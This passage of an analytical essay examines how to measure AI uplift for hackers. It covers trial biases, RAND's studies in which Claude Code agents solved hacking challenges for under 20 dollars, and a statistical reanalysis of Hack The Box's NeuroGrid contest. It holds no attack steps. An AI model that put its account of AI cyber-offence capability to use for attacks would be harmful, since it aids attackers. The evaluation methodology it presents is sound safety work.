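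Among developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

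Researchers usually choose the tasks in a hacking trial, so participants can't hold any back, but people can still decline to take part. Suppose AI adds 40 points for 30 per cent of hackers, all of whom refuse to risk being in the control group, and 10 points for everyone else. The average uplift for all hackers is 19 points, but the trial measures 10. Randomisation cannot correct this, because these hackers decline before the researchers assign anyone to a group. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

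### Models and users that change

The AI being tested can also change during a trial. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that after the researcher's team started designing its experiment, the same model began refusing more requests, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version.

If an update reaches everyone at the same point in their work, the trial measures the average effect of a changing product. But suppose novices take part in the autumn, when the model adds 20 points to anyone's score, and experts take part in the winter, after new refusals have cut this to 10. The trial will seem to show that AI helps novices twice as much as experts. Researchers can prevent this error by mixing novices and experts throughout the trial, and recording the exact version each person used lets them detect it.

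Users change more slowly. One interviewee pointed out that a complete novice with AI might get little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If a second trial finds more uplift than the first, better models and more practised users could both be responsible. Giving one group in the new trial the old model would separate them:

| Invented trial | Uplift with old model | Uplift with new model |
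|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 points | Not available |
| Second year | 9 points | 25 points |

If the participants and tasks are otherwise comparable, the increase from 5 to 9 points reflects changes in how people use AI, and the other 16 points come from the better model. This comparison requires developers to keep old versions available, which is one of the remedies the interviewees proposed.

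### RAND's trial and its follow-up

RAND's two studies show how quickly the AI used in a trial can go out of date. When RAND published the original trial by Aguirre and colleagues on 28 May 2026, coding agents could already solve the challenges that almost all its participants had failed to solve.

In the follow-up, published in June, Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour for less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

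By the time readers saw the original finding of mostly insignificant uplift, it was a poor guide to what attackers could do with AI, though it was not wrong. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that the British institute AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, capabilities would have more than tripled in the eight months between the start of RAND's trial and its publication.

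The way people used AI had also changed. Among the AI users in Yu and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent mainly used general coding agents for penetration testing and 9 per cent mainly used chatbots. We would therefore learn little from a new trial with chatbots about how most of these people now work.

The follow-up still doesn't estimate uplift, because it has no group of novices using the agent. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but the researchers who ran the agents knew the challenges had solutions and could recognise when a program had stalled. Some novices might fail to install the agent, give up after a refusal or stop it too early.

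Suppose no novice can finish a hard attack chain alone, but 60 out of 100 finish it when given the agent. Uplift would be 60 percentage points, or 95 points if 95 finished. The agent-only runs make a large uplift likely, but we can't tell from them whether it is closer to 60 or 95 points. RAND could find out by recruiting novices for an agent group and a new control group. The old control group's results would also be a useful check, since the abilities of unaided novices have probably changed much less than the AI has.

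In the follow-up, an AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Researchers repeating the follow-up should restore the target before each run, or the later model will look faster and cheaper than it is.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed chat transcripts from a 2025 biology laboratory trial and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice. Models from 2026 answered the same questions more accurately. Hacking researchers could also put old participants' questions to new models. This would show whether the advice has improved, but not how many more people would succeed, because better answers would have led participants to ask different questions.

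### What evaluators compare new models with

Many recent evaluations compare a new model with an older one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also compares their cyber results with those of earlier Claude models.

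An older model has an advantage over people as a baseline because evaluators can run it again on new tasks with the same tools and budget, if the developer keeps it available. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares older and newer models on a simulated company network. With ten million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The difference measures progress in AI, but neither figure measures how many people could do the same. The human reference point is the 14-hour estimate mentioned earlier.

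Some decisions also don't need a human control group. For example, the "Critical" rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) depends on what the model can do alone.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend making tests more realistic by adding defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. If these defenders are people, the result would also depend on their skill and on whether they have AI, so evaluators would need to describe this group too and record when it was tested.

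### Choosing a control group

The cheapest option is to reuse human scores from before ChatGPT. These cannot include help from it, and researchers can compare them with new results without paying new participants. This works best for tasks that the organisers have kept secret, because published solutions may be in a model's training data and people may have read them. Old scores don't measure what today's professionals do in their normal work. They are most useful as a reference point for a fixed set of tasks, with the year stated.

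Supervised control groups are the best choice for measuring the full effect of AI. CyLab Academy suggests moving meaningful comparisons between people to classrooms, clubs and local events, where participants can see how others work. Supervision is practical for eight hours but much less so for eight weeks, so it suits short tasks better. Researchers should also report how many people declined to take part because they might have to work without AI.

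Control groups that use ordinary AI are better for deciding whether to release a new model, since many attackers already have older models. "Ordinary AI" needs an exact definition, including the model, its version and whether it can run commands. Otherwise, later researchers cannot reproduce the control group.

Comparing each new model with the latest ordinary AI can hide a large total change, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. If the first model adds 8 points over no AI and each of the next four adds 8 points over the one before, each trial finds only 8 points of uplift, although the fifth model adds 40 points over no AI. A developer could approve every release because each increase looked small.

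For a major release, a trial with three randomly assigned groups would be worthwhile: supervised people without AI, people with a named older model and people with the new one. Suppose they solve 10, 35 and 45 per cent of the tasks. The new model then adds 10 percentage points to what attackers can already do and 35 to what they could do without AI. Detecting the 10-point difference with 80 per cent power at the usual significance threshold would take about 375 people per group, while the 35-point difference would take fewer than 30. If money is short, researchers can make the group without AI much smaller than the other two.

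## Reading the NeuroGrid results number by number

NeuroGrid, a contest Hack The Box ran in November 2025, may be the largest comparison so far of AI-assisted and human-only hacking teams. Teams chose which group to join. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, a briefing from March 2026, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-assisted teams registered. Of these, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one challenge. Both groups had 72 hours for the same 36 challenges, which covered nine subjects at four levels of difficulty.

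The company's headline results are that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams and that the best AI-assisted teams were 4.1 times as fast. But the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

The briefing advises heads of corporate security to redesign jobs and buy more training based on these numbers. Hack The Box sells such training. In October 2026, it also launched a product for testing companies' AI agents and scoring how well staff work with AI (Lagonsin, 2026, *Hack The Box launches AI range for enterprise security teams*). These commercial interests are a good reason to check the numbers, though they don't make them wrong. Hack The Box did not do the recalculations below.

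### Who was in each group

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison", and Help Net Security calls it a cleaner test than the company's 2026 contest. Everyone faced the same challenges, but people entered either an AI event or a human-only event. 0ca (2025), who came fifth in the AI event, writes in *Neurogrid CTF* that it offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams. In another write-up titled *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve, who finished in the top four of the human-only event, reports playing alone.

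To enter the AI event, people had to connect an agent to Hack The Box's systems. Those who managed this were probably more committed than people who signed up for the human-only event out of curiosity, and might have done better even without AI. But some may have been good at building agents and mediocre at hacking. The results can't separate these differences from the effect of AI.

The groups also differed in how much of the work people did. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having a human in the loop. 0ca describes a "purely supervisory" role of starting agents, noticing when they stopped and prompting them to try something else, but worked more interactively with a coding tool on five challenges. Some entries were close to agent-only runs, so the contest mostly compares supervised agents with people, rather than similar people with and without AI.

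The briefing also doesn't describe any check that the human-only teams avoided AI. For a later event, Hack The Box reserved the right to look for automated solving by checking its activity records and suspicious timings. If some human-only teams at NeuroGrid used chatbots, this could have shrunk the published gap.

### How many more challenges the AI-assisted teams solved

Besides the 3.2, Hack The Box reports average solve rates of 27 per cent for AI-assisted teams and 16 per cent for human-only teams. These averages cover only teams that solved at least one challenge: 87 of the 120 active AI-assisted teams and 441 of the 958 active human-only teams. The other teams solved nothing, so the averages for all active teams are:

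- AI-assisted: 27% × 87/120 = 19.6%
- Human-only: 16% × 441/958 = 7.4%

The ratio of means is about 2.7. Hack The Box rounded the 27 and the 16, so the exact ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 2.8, but not 3.2. The average active AI-assisted team solved about seven challenges, compared with between two and three for the average active human-only team.

The same calculation works for every team that registered:

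| Teams counted | AI-assisted | Human-only | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered | 15.1% | 5.3% | 2.9 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 19.6% | 7.4% | 2.7 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |

The ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.7 in the last row because that row leaves out teams that solved nothing, which were 54 per cent of active human-only teams and 27.5 per cent of active AI-assisted teams. Some of those human-only teams may have looked at one challenge for ten minutes and left, in which case the 2.7 partly measures commitment. The 1.7 may understate AI's effect, because if AI helped weak teams get their first solve, those teams pulled down the average among AI-assisted solvers.

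The briefing also gives the share of active AI-assisted teams with a solve as 73.3 per cent, but 87 of 120 is 72.5 per cent. The printed percentage would be right for 88 teams, so readers can't tell whether the count or the percentage is wrong. Using 88 instead of 87 barely changes the ratio of means.

A team needed only one solve to be included in the 27 or 16 per cent figure. Hack The Box's press release nevertheless attributed the 16 per cent to "top human-only teams", and SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) then described both figures as results for top teams.

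### How a few hard challenges affect the 3.2

The 3.2 is higher than 2.7 because it is a mean of ratios. Hack The Box chose this method so that popular challenges would not dominate, but it gives too much influence to challenges that almost nobody solved, as in the earlier invented trial.

One human-only team solved every challenge, so none of the ratios has a zero denominator. But if only one AI-assisted team and one human-only team solve a challenge, the ratio is (1/120)/(1/958), or about 8. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to more than 600, so the result is almost no evidence of which group is better at that challenge.

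Suppose the ratio is 2.7 on 35 challenges and 8 on the last one. The mean, which is the headline figure, is then 2.85. If four more AI-assisted teams solve the last challenge, its ratio becomes 40 and the mean rises to 3.7.

diemoeve reports that only three human-only entrants solved one of NeuroGrid's Medium challenges in secure coding, which involves repairing flawed software. At least one AI-assisted team, 0ca's, solved it too. Hack The Box has not published how many AI-assisted teams did so, but its other figures imply that it was at most seven. The average ratio for secure coding is 5.15, the highest of any subject, and the two write-ups show that the subject had four challenges, so the four ratios add up to 20.6. Each AI solve of this challenge adds 2.66 to its ratio, so eight solves would put that ratio alone above 20.6.

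The number matters because Hack The Box makes a lot of the Medium challenges. It reports average ratios of 2.40 for Very Easy, 3.89 for Medium and 2.97 for Hard, and concludes that AI helps most with medium-difficulty work. 0ca's write-up names 35 of the 36 challenges, and the pattern suggests that ten were Medium and eight were Hard. The Medium average without the secure coding challenge would then be:

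| AI-assisted teams that solved it | Its ratio | Average of the other nine Medium challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 18.6 | 2.3 |

If five AI-assisted teams solved it, the peak at Medium disappears when we leave out this one challenge.

Three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved lower the average, because each has a ratio of zero. 0ca lists two of them as Hard and one as Medium. The briefing's note on methods does not make clear whether Hack The Box included these zeros. If it did, the mean ratio for the other 33 challenges is about 3.5, and their averages would be 4.3 for Medium and 4.0 for Hard. Most of the drop between Medium and Hard, which the briefing calls a "Difficulty Ceiling", would then come from the two Hard challenges with zero ratios. If Hack The Box left the zeros out, its published averages are too high.

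For the easier challenges, the briefing gives the solve rates themselves:

| Difficulty | AI-assisted | Human-only | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 23.5 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 14.2 |
| Medium and Hard (estimated) | About 8% | About 2% | About 6 |

The last row is each group's overall average minus its solves on nine Very Easy and nine Easy challenges. The difference in percentage points is largest on the easiest challenges and shrinks as they get harder. Hack The Box advises companies to deploy AI first to mid-career staff because the ratio is highest at Medium. A company that wants the most additional solved tasks could use the same data to argue for starting with the easiest work.

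The ratio for the Very Easy challenges also depends on how it is averaged. Dividing one group's rate by the other's (42.6 by 19.1) gives 2.23, while Hack The Box's mean of the ratios for each challenge is 2.40. The two results are close because many teams in both groups solved these challenges, so no single ratio could become extreme.

### The best team in each group

The human win by 36 solves to 32, which Hack The Box calls "the critical metric where humans lead", is weak evidence about which group was stronger at the top. There were eight times as many active human-only teams as teams using AI. If all 1,078 active teams had been equally able, a human-only team would have won 89 per cent of the time (958/1,078). Counting only teams that solved something, the figure would still be 84 per cent.

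The best AI-assisted team was CAI, the Alias Robotics agent from the earlier contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it captured 41 of 45 flags. Some challenges had more than one flag, so this matches Hack The Box's figure of 32 of 36 challenges if the four missing flags belonged to four different challenges. CAI ran for 43 of the contest's 72 hours, so its score may not be the highest it could have reached.

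A better argument for a human advantage is that all 120 AI-assisted teams failed on three challenges that the top human-only team solved. The strength of this argument depends on how many other human-only teams solved them. If five of the 958 human-only teams solved one of these challenges, and AI-assisted teams had the same chance of success, all 120 would still fail 53 per cent of the time. If 50 human-only teams solved it, 120 failures would be very unlikely under the same assumption, and we could conclude that AI-assisted teams were worse at that challenge.

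Hack The Box attributes the three failures to a lack of creativity. Two of them were on challenges that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs. 0ca attributes trouble with this kind of challenge to the tools, whose long outputs fill up the model's limited working memory. Better software around the same model might fix that without making the model more creative.

Budgets also held some teams back. 0ca started with a free model and did not try OpenAI's Codex until the last day because of the cost. Codex then solved two Medium and two Hard challenges. 0ca concludes that it would have been better to run several agents on every challenge from the start. The "ceiling" in the briefing therefore partly reflects what entrants could afford in November 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

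### Career stages taken from the final ranking

The briefing divides the results into three career stages:

| Label | Teams included | Ratio of solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| Early career | All active teams | 3.2 |
| Mid career | Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Elite | Top 5% | 1.69 |

The briefing contains no information about anyone's career. The labels are based on final rank, so they have the problem described earlier with tiers defined by the results. The groups also overlap. "Early career" includes every elite team, as well as any professional with 20 years' experience who solved one challenge.

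The 3.2 therefore isn't an estimate for beginners. More than a quarter of the active teams in each group solved nothing, so the lowest quarter of AI-assisted teams did exactly as badly as the lowest quarter of human-only teams. That doesn't support the briefing's claim that AI dramatically lifts lower-skilled teams. AI may still have helped many beginners, but we would need to know who the beginners were to tell.

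It isn't clear which teams are in the top 5 per cent either. Hack The Box writes that it filtered both groups "by overall ranking percentile". If it took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, it compared 6 AI-assisted teams with 48 human-only teams. If it combined the groups first, it took the top 54 teams overall, and we don't know how many of those were AI-assisted.

A combined cut would make the groups look similar, because it would include only high-scoring teams. If the lowest-scoring team in the top 54 had 20 solves, every team would have between 20 and 36. The average for one group could then be at most 1.8 times the average for the other, however much AI helped. Separate cuts are more likely, since the events were separate, but then the result for elite AI-assisted teams is based on six teams.

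Even with separate cuts, the ratio would tend to fall towards the top because nobody can solve more than 36 challenges. Once human-only teams average 18, the ratio of means can't exceed 2. The difference in the number of solves may have grown at the same time. CAI solved 32 challenges, and 0ca's fifth-placed agent solved about 30, so suppose the top six averaged 30. If we treat the 1.69 as a ratio of means, the top human-only teams averaged about 18:

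| Teams | AI-assisted | Human-only | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active | 7.05 | 2.65 | 2.7 | 4.4 challenges |
| Top 5% (rough estimate) | 30 | 18 | 1.7 | 12 challenges |

Hack The Box describes the elite AI-assisted teams as "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable", but a lead of 12 challenges out of 36 would be a large difference in capability. The estimate of 12 is rough because 1.69 is a mean of ratios. Even so, the top human-only teams would have had to average more than 25 solves for the lead to be as small as it was among all active teams.

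The briefing also says that the two groups are near parity in coding and reverse engineering at the elite level, but it gives ratios of 2.09 and 2.17. Those ratios mean that one group solved about twice as many challenges as the other, which is not parity, and both are above the elite average of 1.69. They may be the ratios for all active teams. Either way, an elite-level result in any one subject would compare six teams with 48 on only four challenges.

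### Whether AI-assisted teams were faster

According to the briefing, AI-assisted teams were 43 per cent faster among all teams that solved a challenge, 186 per cent faster in the top 10 per cent and 312 per cent faster in the top 5 per cent. "312 per cent faster" means human-only teams took 4.12 times as long. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, also from March 2026, reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average across all teams that solved a challenge.

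Both statements could be true if one uses medians and the other uses means. Suppose three teams in each group solve a challenge:

| | Times in minutes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 100, 200, 300 | 200 | 200 |
| AI-assisted | 60, 140, 460 | 140 | 220 |

The AI-assisted teams are 43 per cent faster by the median, but their mean time is 10 per cent longer because one team took so long. Hack The Box used medians and tells readers in its briefing, "Don't dismiss AI speed based on aggregate totals alone." This advice would make sense if another summary of the data had made the AI-assisted teams look slow.

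Hack The Box's press release and its blog post *Stop hiring like it's 2025* both report that "lower-performing" AI-assisted teams were 12.5 per cent slower. This figure isn't in the briefing. It may describe a lower tier, or all solving teams under a different name. The full report advertised in the blog post might settle this, but the download page, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, lists only a briefing and a response plan, with no fuller analysis or dataset.

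The published medians also leave out every team that failed. On the Very Easy challenges, 42.6 per cent of AI-assisted teams and 19.1 per cent of human-only teams succeeded. If all teams in each group were ranked from fastest to slowest, the median solver would therefore be about 21 per cent of the way down the AI-assisted ranking but about 10 per cent of the way down the human-only one. Comparing teams at the same percentile of each ranking would make AI look faster than the published medians do.

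A more serious problem is that it is unclear from the briefing whether a solve time runs from the start of the contest or from when a team opened the challenge. In its report on the 2026 contest, Hack The Box counted minutes from the start of the event. If it did the same for NeuroGrid, the speed figures partly measure how many challenges a team could work on at once.

For example, suppose a person and an agent both need two hours for each of four challenges. The person works on them one after another and finishes at hours two, four, six and eight, so the median finishing time is five hours. The agent runs four copies at once, one per challenge, and finishes them all at hour two. It appears to be two and a half times as fast, although it needed as long as the person for each challenge.

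This would matter a great deal at NeuroGrid, where 0ca spread the 36 challenges across six machines from the beginning. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI solved 15 challenges in the first hour, which a person playing alone would struggle to match even if every challenge were easy. Such a clock would also count delays unrelated to the AI's speed. One of CAI's rivals started 15 hours late, and 0ca's four Codex solves came on the last day because 0ca had been saving money. A few such delays could lengthen the mean time for AI-assisted teams without changing the median much.

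Working in parallel is an advantage, and an attacker could use it too. But it is different from solving a given problem faster, and a company could get some of the same benefit by hiring more people.

Hack The Box and SecurityBrief also presented the speed figures as output. Hack The Box's press release credits AI with "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams", and SecurityBrief reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks. Output in this contest is the number of challenges solved, which Hack The Box measured separately. For elite teams, the ratio of AI-assisted to human-only solves was 1.69. If the top human-only teams averaged 18 solves, 4.1 times that would be about 74, but the contest had only 36 challenges.

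### What the data support and what could be released

The clearest result is that active AI-assisted teams were more likely to solve at least one challenge. 72.5 per cent of them did, compared with 46.0 per cent of the other active teams. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 26.5-point gap is about 18 to 35 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, but differences between the people who entered the two events plausibly could. Active AI-assisted teams also solved more than two and a half times as many challenges on average.

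NeuroGrid is good evidence about what AI agents could do in late 2025. With some human supervision, the agents together solved 33 of 36 challenges, and one team solved 32. That result is meaningful without a comparison with people, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps beginners, mid-career staff or experts.

Hack The Box could settle many of the open questions by publishing a 36-row table showing how many AI-assisted and how many human-only teams solved each challenge. Readers could then calculate the exact ratio of means, see which challenges contribute most to the 3.2 figure, and judge whether the three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved also went unsolved by nearly all human-only teams. The table would reveal little private information, because competitors could already see solve counts during the event.

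The questions about speed and rank need anonymous records for each team:

- **Solves and times.** For each challenge, when the team opened it, when it submitted each flag and when it stopped working. Analysts could use these to draw survival curves that include the teams that failed.
- **Team details.** The number of people, the models and budget they used, and how much they directed the AI. 0ca has published logs of most of its own attempts, so this is feasible for at least some entrants.
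- **Earlier results.** Hack The Box has more than four million members, and many competitors probably have a record on its platform from before they used AI agents. Analysts could base skill tiers on those records instead of on the final ranking.

Analysts could use earlier results to compare AI-assisted and human-only teams that had previously performed equally well. It would be better still for Hack The Box to invite teams willing to compete with or without AI to the next contest, and give a randomly chosen half of them an agent and the credits to run it. If 958 teams took part and 46 per cent of those without AI solved at least one challenge, analysts would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent among those with AI.
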